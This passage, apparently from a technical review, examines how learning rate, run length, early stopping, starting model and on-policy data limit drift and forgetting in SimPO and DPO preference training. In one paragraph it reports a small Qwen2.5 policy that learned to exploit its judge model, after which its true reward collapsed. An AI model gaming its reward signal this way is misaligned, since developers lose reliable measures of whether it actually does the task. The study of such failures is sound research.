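A training run takes a limited number of steps, and each step changes each weight by a limited amount. Developers can therefore limit drift, with or without a reference model, by lowering the learning rate, which scales every update, or by shortening the run. Both settings are outside the loss, and they limit how far the model can move regardless of direction.

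### How far a weight can move

Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser, meaning an algorithm that turns gradients into changes in the weights. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. Apart from a correction in the early steps, it then makes this change:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

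Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient is the same at every step, $m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{v}$ equals its absolute value, so the weight moves by $\eta$ per step regardless of the gradient's size. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $m$ stays close to zero and the weight barely moves. A weight usually moves by $\eta$ or less per step, but a large gradient after many steps of small ones can move it by several times $\eta$.

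Meng and colleagues trained on prompts from UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 preference pairs, in batches of 128. One epoch is therefore about 480 steps. Their learning rate rises in a straight line over the first 10% of the steps and then falls to zero along half a cosine wave. It averages half its peak in both phases, so with a peak of $10^{-6}$ the most that a weight can normally move is

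$$480 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-6} = 2.4 \times 10^{-4}$$

A weight reaches this limit only if every step pushes it the same way. If each step had a random direction, most of the movement would cancel and a typical weight would end about $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ from where it started. That is close to the $10^{-5}$ tolerance Mukherjee and colleagues used when they counted most of a SimPO model's weights as unchanged. A low learning rate, along with rounding, probably helps explain that result.

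For comparison, the supervised fine-tuning that produced the two "Base" starting models used a peak rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ on about 200,000 conversations. The same calculation gives a limit of about 0.016, which is 65 times as large.

Adam also changes how the settings in the loss affect training. Multiplying a loss by ten multiplies $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ equally, so the steps stay the same size, as Gao and colleagues mention when discussing their own experiments. The factor $\beta$ in front of the DPO gradient therefore cancels, and $\beta$ matters only through the gradient weight. The steps still shrink as the gradient weight fades, because with Adam's usual settings $\sqrt{v}$ reflects roughly the last thousand steps, so in a short run it stays large after the gradients have shrunk.

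### Why a limit on weights doesn't limit behaviour

Suppose a unit adds up 4,096 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a weight, and every weight changes by $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$. If the changes have random signs, the sum typically shifts by 0.015. If each change matches the sign of its input, the sum shifts by 0.98. Training tends to coordinate the changes this way because every weight moves in a direction that lowers the same loss. If the sum is the model's score for a token, a shift of 0.98 multiplies that token's odds by 2.7. A large network also has dozens of layers, and a change in one layer alters the inputs to the next.

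A standard approximation describes the effect on the whole policy. For a small change $\delta$ in the full set of weights,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} F\, \delta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how much the output probabilities change with each combination of weight changes. Some combinations change them a lot and others hardly at all, so two models whose weights have moved equally far can have very different KL divergences from the starting model.

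Because the formula is quadratic in $\delta$, doubling the number of steps quadruples the KL divergence if the model moves steadily in one direction. Gao and colleagues saw roughly this growth in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Under the approximation, halving the learning rate has the same effect as halving the number of steps.

Even a limit on KL divergence wouldn't fully limit how much a policy's behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small, targeted change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence, and that other changes increase the divergence without affecting the reward.

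### The learning-rate sweep on Llama 3

The most direct evidence on learning rates comes from a problem that users noticed. After Meng and colleagues released their SimPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, many users told them that it did worse on tests of specific abilities, such as GSM8K and MMLU. The team then trained the same starting model at different learning rates and gave the models both tests without worked examples in the prompt. They published the results in September 2024:

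| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, rate $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, rate $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, rate $10^{-6}$ (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, SimPO achieved two-thirds of the gain in conversation that it did at $10^{-6}$ and lost only 1.5 points in mathematics. Doubling the rate added 9.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered GSM8K by another 19.6 points and MMLU by 7.4. The loss in mathematics grew fourteenfold, although the limit on weight movement only doubled.

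Going below $5 \times 10^{-7}$ wasn't worthwhile, because the lowest rate preserved less than one more point in mathematics and lowered the conversation score by 5.8 points. The table has no rate between $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, so it can't show whether forgetting set in gradually or suddenly. Other models may behave differently, since the learning rate made almost no difference for Gemma 2 9B.

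The sweep doesn't show that a reference model would have prevented the forgetting. Meng and colleagues trained both the released SimPO model and a DPO model, which does use a reference model in training, on the relabelled data described earlier. On GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt, the starting model scored 68.7%, the SimPO model 55.7% and the DPO model 54.5%.

The measured damage also depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples. With five examples, the released model scored about half a point below the starting model on MMLU, compared with 6.8 points below without examples. On GSM8K, the drop was 13 points with examples and 21 without. Some of the forgetting may therefore be in how the model handles a question without examples, rather than in what it knows.

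### Published learning rates

Meng and colleagues searched rates from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ separately for each method. In 2025, Pan and colleagues ran a similar search on newer models, again with batches of 128 and a single epoch. The last column of the table applies the calculation above to both sets of results, assuming 480 steps:

| Starting model | Published | SimPO learning rate | Limit on weight movement |
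|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base 7B | 2024 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $0.7 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 2024 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Llama-3-Base 8B | 2024 | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 2024 | $10^{-6}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Llama-3.2-Base 3B | 2025 | $10^{-6}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Llama-3.2-Instruct 3B | 2025 | $10^{-6}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
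| Qwen2.5-Base 7B | 2025 | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 2025 | $10^{-6}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |

On the four newer models, DPO's best learning rates ranged from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ and were never higher than SimPO's. Pan and colleagues' tuned learning rates give no evidence for their claim that training without a reference model requires stricter conditions to prevent forgetting.

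However, those rates are weak evidence about forgetting, because Pan and colleagues judged their models mainly on conversation benchmarks. In the Llama 3 sweep, a rate of $10^{-6}$ gave the best AlpacaEval 2 score but the worst GSM8K score. For three of the four newer models, the best rate for SimPO was the highest in the final search, so a higher one might have improved the conversation scores further, with unknown harm to other abilities.

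SimPO's developers warn that a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, not far above this range, can make the model produce incoherent sentences or completely repetitive responses. They recommend trying $3 \times 10^{-7}$, $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$.

How far a run can move the weights depends on the number of steps as well as the learning rate. In the 2026 experiment on confident errors, Huang and colleagues used a rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is high by these standards, but on only 3,000 pairs. With the schedule above and batches of 128, the run would take 24 steps and could move a weight by at most $0.6 \times 10^{-4}$, less than any run in the table. With batches of 8, it would take 375 steps and the limit would be $9.4 \times 10^{-4}$, about four times the largest value in the table.

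### One epoch or several

In preliminary experiments, Meng and colleagues tried one, two and three epochs. A single epoch generally worked best for SimPO, DPO and the other methods.

Pan and colleagues measured the effect of a second epoch of DPO. It raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of Llama-3.2-3B-Base from 10.5 to 11.0 and lowered that of the Instruct version from 36.3 to 35.2. The win rates without length control changed by 0.2 points or less. Limiting training to one epoch therefore lowered scores by at most 0.5 points in these two cases, but both runs used a reference model and neither comparison tested other abilities.

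A model may learn little more from pairs it has already seen. Gao and colleagues found something similar with reward models, whose loss is much like DPO's. Training a reward model for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the quality of the responses it selected, while training for one epoch on four times as much data improved them substantially. Extra epochs can also do harm. In Huang and colleagues' eight-epoch DPO run, confident errors rose by almost half.

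Planning a run half as long limits possible movement more than stopping a long run halfway. With the schedule above, a run has used 39% of its movement limit after a quarter of the steps, 78% after half and 97% after three-quarters. Stopping halfway therefore removes only about a fifth of the possible movement, while planning half as many steps removes half of it. The planned short run also ends with very small updates, whereas a checkpoint saved halfway through a long run comes from a period when the updates were still large.

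### Small steps or few steps

An experiment with supervised fine-tuning suggests that a low learning rate and a short run are not interchangeable, although they are in the approximation for KL divergence. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained a Mistral model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, once at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and once at $10^{-5}$.

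KL divergence from the starting point rose faster at the higher learning rate and finished slightly higher, at a level the lower rate is expected to reach with more steps. The safety score was slightly lower. But the helpfulness score, which came from a reward model, fell much further than would be expected from such small differences.

One explanation is that the high-rate run crossed a threshold in KL divergence, near which a small increase greatly reduces helpfulness. In a wider comparison, Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral and four Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K for one or two epochs, with learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $6 \times 10^{-5}$. Helpfulness fell as KL divergence grew, and it nearly collapsed in every model at around 0.3 nats per token, or 30 nats over a 100-token response. Larger models forgot less.

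The other explanation is that large steps cause damage that KL divergence doesn't measure. The two Alpaca runs don't show which explanation is right, because they ended at different divergences. Either way, a developer who wants to limit movement has some reason to prefer many small steps to a few large ones. Small steps take more computing time, since a run at a tenth of the learning rate needs about ten times as many steps to move the model equally far.

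### Early stopping in place of a KL penalty

Early stopping means ending a run before further training lowers quality, or keeping a checkpoint from before the decline. If this worked as well as a KL penalty, a reference-free loss would lose little by omitting the penalty.

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning against a reward model of the same size, using several strengths of KL penalty. The gold score, their stand-in for human judgment, depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier but didn't improve it at any given distance, so they compared the penalty's effect to early stopping. They set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

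Their formula for the gold score also suggests that stopping too early is cheaper than stopping too late. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ fitted to the data, the gain in gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(c_1 - c_2 \log d)$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = c_1/c_2 - 1$. Since KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, $d$ is roughly proportional to the number of steps. The formula then gives the share of the best possible gain that a run keeps:

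| Steps taken, relative to the best stopping point | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 0% |

These percentages combine two approximations, and Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails near the starting point. The asymmetry is still a good argument for short runs when developers don't know exactly where the peak is.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) also found the rise and fall in quality that Rafailov and colleagues saw in DPO and similar methods. The pattern appeared on four datasets, both in online methods, which train on fresh responses from the policy, and in offline ones, which use a fixed set of pairs. *AlphaDPO* (2024) compared its α-DPO loss with SimPO at four checkpoints during training. The win rate of α-DPO fell only modestly as KL divergence grew.

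Some developers have since dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) cite the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, who left it out for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. Ackermann and colleagues write that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result.

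The evidence for treating the two as equivalent has several weaknesses. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also used PPO, which penalises movement away from a recent version of the policy and so slows its movement away from the starting model. PPO therefore restrained their runs even without a KL penalty, whereas SimPO's loss has no term that does this.

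Lambert disagrees with them on the central point, writing that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, although training may need more steps to get there. If so, two policies at the same distance can differ in quality depending on how they reached it. The $\beta$ sweep by Liu and colleagues gives this view some indirect support, because the scores still depended on $\beta$ even though checkpoints were chosen by held-out loss, which is a form of early stopping. However, held-out loss is a poor guide to quality, so better-chosen checkpoints might have differed less.

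Equal gold scores don't imply equal behaviour either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that, at the same KL divergence, Gao and colleagues' penalised policies scored higher than the unpenalised ones on the reward model used in training. The two kinds of policy must therefore have learned different things, even though their gold scores were the same. The gold score measures the quality of answers to instructions, so the experiment can't show which kind would forget more mathematics.

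Dropping the penalty is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, with a larger model as the judge. The policy learned to exploit the judge, even though the judge could see the correct answers, and the true reward collapsed. Early stopping could have saved a checkpoint from before the collapse, but it couldn't have changed the direction of training. The policy reached a higher true reward when they added a penalty on large gradients, which steers training away from solutions where the reward changes sharply.

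Early stopping also ends training on all preference pairs at once, even though the policy learns some pairs faster than others. A reference model lets each pair's influence fade at a different rate.

Early stopping is thus a reasonable way to avoid the decline in average quality that comes with too much training, if developers can tell when to stop. None of these experiments compares early stopping with a KL penalty for a reference-free preference loss, and none shows that it protects abilities outside the preference data.

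### Batch size, warm-up and low-rank adapters

Batch size affects drift because it sets the number of steps in an epoch. With 61,000 pairs, reducing the batch size from 128 to 32 increases the number of steps to about 1,900 and raises the movement limit at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ from $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9.5 \times 10^{-4}$. Gradients from small batches are noisier, so more of the movement cancels out, but a developer who shrinks the batch to save memory may still need a lower learning rate. Meng and colleagues tried batches of 32, 64 and 128 and generally got the best results with 128.

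Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually at the start of a run. At Adam's first step, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both come from a single batch, so nearly every weight moves by the full learning rate, however weak or noisy its gradient. Warm-up keeps these early steps small until the averages are more reliable, but it doesn't change the limit on total movement. Meng and colleagues used 10% of the run for warm-up, or about 48 steps, and Pan and colleagues used 6%.

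Low-rank adapters (LoRA) restrict which changes are possible. They freeze each original weight matrix $W$ and train two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as $W$ has. Because $A$ and $B$ are multiplied together, adapters usually need higher learning rates, and the limit on weight movement calculated above doesn't apply to them.

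Adapters don't reliably prevent forgetting. Sabbaghi and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained in mathematics and fine-tuned it on 25,000 coding examples. Ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged its mathematical ability, so they switched to rank-16 adapters with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, still fell from 73.0% to 42.3%, while its score on the coding test MBPP+ rose only from 57.1% to 62.5%.

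With adapters, saving memory is a weaker reason to drop the reference model. The frozen weights are still those of the starting model, so switching the adapter off gives the reference probabilities without a second copy in memory, though computing them still takes time.

The amount of forgetting also depended on the model's earlier training. Sabbaghi and colleagues had trained another version of the same mathematics model with their own method, which favours policies whose reward stays high when later training changes them. With the same adapters, learning rate and coding examples, that version's MATH500 score fell only from 73.0% to 64.5%, and it did equally well on the coding test.

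## The starting model and the source of the training pairs

The same loss and learning rate can damage one model and leave another intact. The model's state before preference training and the source of the responses in the preference pairs may explain the difference. Published experiments often change both at once, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

### How far a model needs to move

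Suppose the starting model gives a good answer to a prompt with probability $p$. The nearest policy that gives only good answers keeps their relative probabilities and divides each of them by $p$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other such policy has a lower reverse KL divergence from the start. Every remaining response has become $1/p$ times as probable, so the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log \frac{1}{p}$$

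A model that starts with 90% good answers needs to move only 0.11 nats, compared with 2.3 nats for one that starts with 10% and 6.9 nats for one that starts with 0.1%. A strong starting model can therefore reach the training goal with little drift.

Preference losses can keep changing a model that already answers well, because a label only ranks two responses and SimPO's target margin is the same for strong and weak models. If weaker models wrote the pairs, even the chosen response may be worse than the strong model's own answer. A strong model's scores can also fall further. Llama-3-Instruct lost 18 points on GSM8K with SimPO, nearly two-thirds of Mistral-Base's starting score.

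If the starting model is weak, a model kept close to it will keep giving poor answers. The settings that Pan and colleagues chose by tuning are consistent with this. With both of their base models, DPO did best at $\beta = 0.005$, the weakest restraint they tried, which lets a pair's margin rise by about 440 nats before its gradient weight falls to 0.1. With the instruction-tuned versions, it did best at 0.05 and 0.01, which allow 44 and 220 nats. Meng and colleagues saw a similar pattern with SimPO. A small $\beta$ helped Mistral-Base, while a $\beta$ of 10 could work better for Llama-3-Instruct. In both papers, the base and instruction-tuned models trained on different pairs, so the strength of the starting model may not be the only cause.

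### Gemma 2 kept its mathematics

After the complaints about their Llama 3 model, Meng and colleagues applied SimPO and DPO to Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's instruction-tuned model with 9 billion parameters. They tested GSM8K and MMLU without worked examples, as in the Llama 3 learning-rate sweep:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1 | 40.8 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
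| DPO | 67.8 | 58.9 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, rate $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 71.7 | 58.3 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, rate $8 \times 10^{-7}$ (released model) | 72.4 | 59.1 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, rate $10^{-6}$ | 71.0 | 58.3 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

SimPO added about 20 points on AlpacaEval 2 at every learning rate without lowering the mathematics score. Human judgments confirmed the conversational gain. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, the released version ranked 25th and the starting model ranked 36th.

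Llama 3 lost 21 points on GSM8K at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while Gemma 2 lost none. The two models differed less at lower rates, and Llama 3 also kept nearly all of its mathematical ability at $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Gemma 2's conversation score had already levelled off at the lowest rate in the table, and its GSM8K score fell by less than a point between the lowest and highest rates. Gemma 2 may have a higher learning-rate limit that these runs didn't reach.

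### Why the two models might differ

Meng and colleagues suggested that the two models differ in some underlying way and left this for further investigation. Their results rule out some simpler explanations. The missing reference model can't be the cause, because DPO, which uses one, also preserved Gemma 2's mathematics and damaged Llama 3's. The data recipe was nearly the same for both models: UltraFeedback prompts, up to five responses from the model itself, and labels from a reward model called ArmoRM. Gemma 2 also started 9 points higher on GSM8K, so a low starting score doesn't explain why its mathematics held up.

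Too much pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from the web and other sources, may make a model easier to damage in later training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, each on the same instruction data. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval and 2% worse on ARC, about level with a checkpoint pre-trained on half as much text.

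To find out why, they pre-trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had been pre-trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. More pre-training improved the model but also made it more sensitive to changes in its weights, and eventually the added sensitivity outweighed the improvement.

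The explanation is plausible for Llama 3 8B, which was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 94 times as many as an older rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends for the best use of computation. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on about 8 trillion, which fits the explanation. But Springer and colleagues found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B had roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, which is between the 430 for the larger OLMo model and the 2,500 at which the smaller one began to decline. The OLMo experiments also used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs.

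A related explanation concerns how pre-training ends. The sharpness of a model measures how steeply its loss curves upward in the most sensitive direction. If training moves the weights a distance $d$ in that direction from a low point of the loss, the loss rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\, d^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the sharpness. Doubling the sharpness doubles the damage from the same movement. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the effect found by Springer and colleagues to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate late in pre-training, which lets the model settle into sharper regions.

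They also fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at several learning rates and compared them at equal training loss. Higher rates made the models worse at general tasks and rotated their internal representations further from the starting model's. In a single step, the rotation grew in proportion to the learning rate, but the improvement in loss grew more slowly. Training with larger steps therefore rotates the representations more for the same improvement in loss.

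*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it changes the sharpness. Pre-training with a method that seeks flatter regions of the loss gave models a better trade-off between learning and forgetting during later fine-tuning. Higher learning rates and a shorter final decay in pre-training had similar benefits.

Sharpness could explain why Llama 3 was so sensitive to the learning rate and Gemma 2 wasn't, but these experiments don't compare the two models' sharpness. One could test this by adding equal noise to both models' weights and seeing which loses more accuracy on GSM8K.

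It is less likely that Gemma models in general resist forgetting. Gemma 3 1B, one of the four models that Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned, also forgot. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models from three families before and after training on legal and medical data. Supervised fine-tuning on the legal data reduced knowledge and skills by 11.3% in the Gemma 3 models and 4.3% in the Llama models, while the Qwen models stayed stable. Larger models didn't consistently forget less.

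### Base and instruction-tuned starting models

Two teams compared DPO and SimPO from both kinds of starting model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The rows for Mistral and Llama 3 come from Meng and colleagues, and the others from Pan and colleagues:

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
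| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 6.1 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 18.6 | 24.8 | 34.7 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 19.0 | 36.3 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 31.2 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

SimPO beat DPO whenever training started from a base model. When it started from an instruction-tuned model, SimPO won two comparisons and lost two, both on the newer models. These results might suggest that a weak starting model benefits from having no reference model, but they do not establish it.

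However, the training pairs changed along with the starting model. The base models trained on UltraFeedback's original responses, which other models had written. For the instruction-tuned models, both teams kept the prompts but had each model write five or six new responses to each one. A reward model then picked the best and worst responses to form a pair. Meng and colleagues also couldn't tell whether developers had already trained the instruction-tuned models on preferences.

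Pan and colleagues think the pairs explain the pattern, because a model's own responses differ less in length. In the original pairs, the shorter response was on average 47% shorter than the longer one. In the regenerated pairs, the difference was 30% for Llama 3.2 and 22% for Qwen2.5, so SimPO's length normalisation had less to correct.

An experiment by Meng and colleagues supports this. They added length normalisation to DPO and kept the reference model. On Mistral-Base, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 15.1 to 21.0, almost as high as SimPO's. On Mistral-Instruct, where chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths, the score fell from 26.8 to 21.7. Much of SimPO's advantage on Mistral-Base seems to come from correcting for length rather than from being free to move away from a weak starting model.

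Whether the starting model was a base or an instruct version didn't predict forgetting well either. The model family mattered more, as SimPO lowered GSM8K scores by 5 to 6 points for the two Mistral models and by 15 to 18 points for the two Llama 3 models.

### Better preference labels

Meng and colleagues also changed the labels while keeping the starting model fixed. They had first used a small reward model called PairRM to rank Llama-3-Instruct's responses, and then replaced it with the stronger ArmoRM. Besides raising the conversation scores of SimPO and DPO, the new labels reduced forgetting with most losses. GSM8K scores, with five worked examples in the prompt, were higher for seven of the nine:

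| Loss | GSM8K with PairRM labels | GSM8K with ArmoRM labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 54.5 |
| R-DPO | 43.9 | 53.0 |
| IPO | 58.2 | 56.3 |
| KTO | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| SimPO | 50.7 | 55.7 |
| RRHF | 66.1 | 58.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 66.6 | 68.2 |
| CPO | 67.4 | 67.8 |
| ORPO | 64.6 | 66.7 |

SimPO's $\beta$ rose at the same time, so the labels may not account for all of its improvement. Even with better labels, SimPO lost 13 points and DPO lost 14.

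The choice of loss also mattered less with the new labels. DPO and SimPO both had a 47.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 without length control, and they scored 35.2% and 36.5% on Arena-Hard.

### Why a model's own responses hold it near its start

On-policy data consists of responses sampled from the model being trained, or from a recent version of it. Training on this data changes the probabilities of text the model already writes. A response with a probability of $10^{-30}$ will practically never be sampled, so training can't directly reinforce it.

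In the earlier example, the starting model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Suppose A is wrong and both B and C are right. Reinforcement learning samples responses and reinforces the right ones in proportion to how often they appear, so in the ideal case it ends with B at 0.60 and C at 0.40. The reverse KL divergence from the starting model is then $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that always give C ends with C at 1, and the divergence is $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats. The fine-tuned policy's divergence is more than twice as large, even though both policies always give a right response.

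Shenfeld and colleagues call this tendency RL's Razor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. Stronger models wrote the answers used for supervised fine-tuning in mathematics and chemistry. The team trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the two methods by their best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks.

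With reinforcement learning, scores on unrelated tasks stayed almost unchanged as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning did not reach similar skill without losing old abilities, most sharply in mathematics. Forward KL divergence on the new task predicted the forgetting with both methods, in the language models and in the small image network described earlier.

They also used the image network to test whether the algorithm or the data was responsible for the reduced forgetting. They calculated the correct labels closest to the starting model's own predictions, and a network trained on these labels with supervised learning forgot even less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning. Another network, given supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned network, matched its teacher. How well a network kept its old abilities therefore depended on the distribution it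 learned, not on whether it was trained by reinforcement learning.

*Retaining by Doing* reports the same contrast in larger models. In the table, the gain is the rise in accuracy on the new task, and the drop is the average fall on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement:

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop |
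|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

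Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. So in these experiments, fresh samples from the policy produced most of the effect that people often attribute to the reference model.

### What carries over to fixed preference pairs

SimPO and DPO normally train on a fixed set of pairs, so they don't automatically get this protection against forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO on the chemistry task, with correct responses from the supervised data and incorrect ones from an outside model. The model forgot roughly as much as it did with supervised fine-tuning. An on-policy method that trained only on correct responses did about as well as full reinforcement learning. The protection therefore didn't come from training on incorrect responses.

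This was a harsh test of SimPO. The learning rates ran from $10^{-5}$ to $9 \times 10^{-5}$, at least ten times the highest rate Meng and colleagues used, and the loss as printed has no length normalisation. Thede and colleagues found much less forgetting with fixed pairs and DPO, which uses a reference model. Under matched training conditions, capabilities fell by an average of 2.7% with DPO and 12.7% with supervised fine-tuning.

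A compromise that takes little compute is to sample responses from the starting model once, before training, as in the instruction-tuned settings above. This may not be enough, because *Retaining by Doing* found that supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's correct answers still caused severe forgetting. Training on answers newly sampled from the model at the start of each epoch gave at least comparable accuracy on the new task, with little or no forgetting.

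The failure of one-time sampling is surprising, because the starting model's correct answers are samples from the always-correct policy nearest to it. It probably fails because a dataset contains only a few of those samples. If each prompt has one 300-token response with an average log-probability of −0.5 nats per token, a model that memorises the response moves 150 nats from the starting model on that prompt. Fresh samples would instead pull the model towards a variety of answers.

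Another problem with fixed preference pairs is that a bad response stays in the data after it becomes rare, so the loss keeps lowering its probability. This continues until the gradient weight fades, which can take a drop of more than a hundred nats in log-probability. In on-policy training, a rare response drops out of the samples, and training stops pushing it down. Responses from the same model may also be more alike, and Razin and colleagues found that pairs of similar responses are the most likely to make the chosen response less probable.

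Drawing the pairs from the model's own responses gives only limited protection against drift. Llama 3's pairs were drawn this way, and its mathematics performance still fell sharply at the highest learning rate. Sampling new pairs during training might help, but neither *Retaining by Doing* nor Shenfeld and colleagues tried it with a preference loss.

### Whether diverse prompts protect abilities

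Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's low drift partly to diverse preference data, but they did not test this by varying the range of prompts. Their results show that diverse data isn't enough to prevent drift, because Llama 3 and Gemma 2 trained on the same UltraFeedback prompts and only one of them kept its mathematical ability.

Diversity might still help with abilities that the prompts exercise. Scores on ARC and HellaSwag generally rose after preference training. Meng and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback contains prompts similar to those tests, but they didn't check for overlap.

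Thede and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. They trained the same medium-sized models on a legal mixture and on an equally large sample from Tülu 3, a broad general-purpose dataset, with all other settings fixed. The general data had no consistent advantage. It led to slightly more forgetting in mathematics and reasoning and weakened refusals of unsafe requests, but it made the models more robust to rephrased questions and better at following a required output format. Removing the general examples from the legal mixture also had mixed effects.

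The contrast between the two datasets was modest, since only 40% of the legal preference data and half of the supervised data concerned law. The experiments also combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO and included no reference-free loss. Isolating the effect of diversity would require training one starting model with SimPO on several sets of pairs that match in size, source and label quality and differ only in the range of their prompts. Neither team did this, so neither tested whether diverse prompts limit drift without a reference model.

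## Measuring drift on held-out data and choosing when to stop

The precautions described so far don't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities, so developers also need to measure what training does to it. Measuring the loss and the log-probabilities of held-out responses takes little compute at any point in a run. Win rates and most ability tests take more compute because the model has to write answers, but they come closer to measuring what users will get.

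### Training loss

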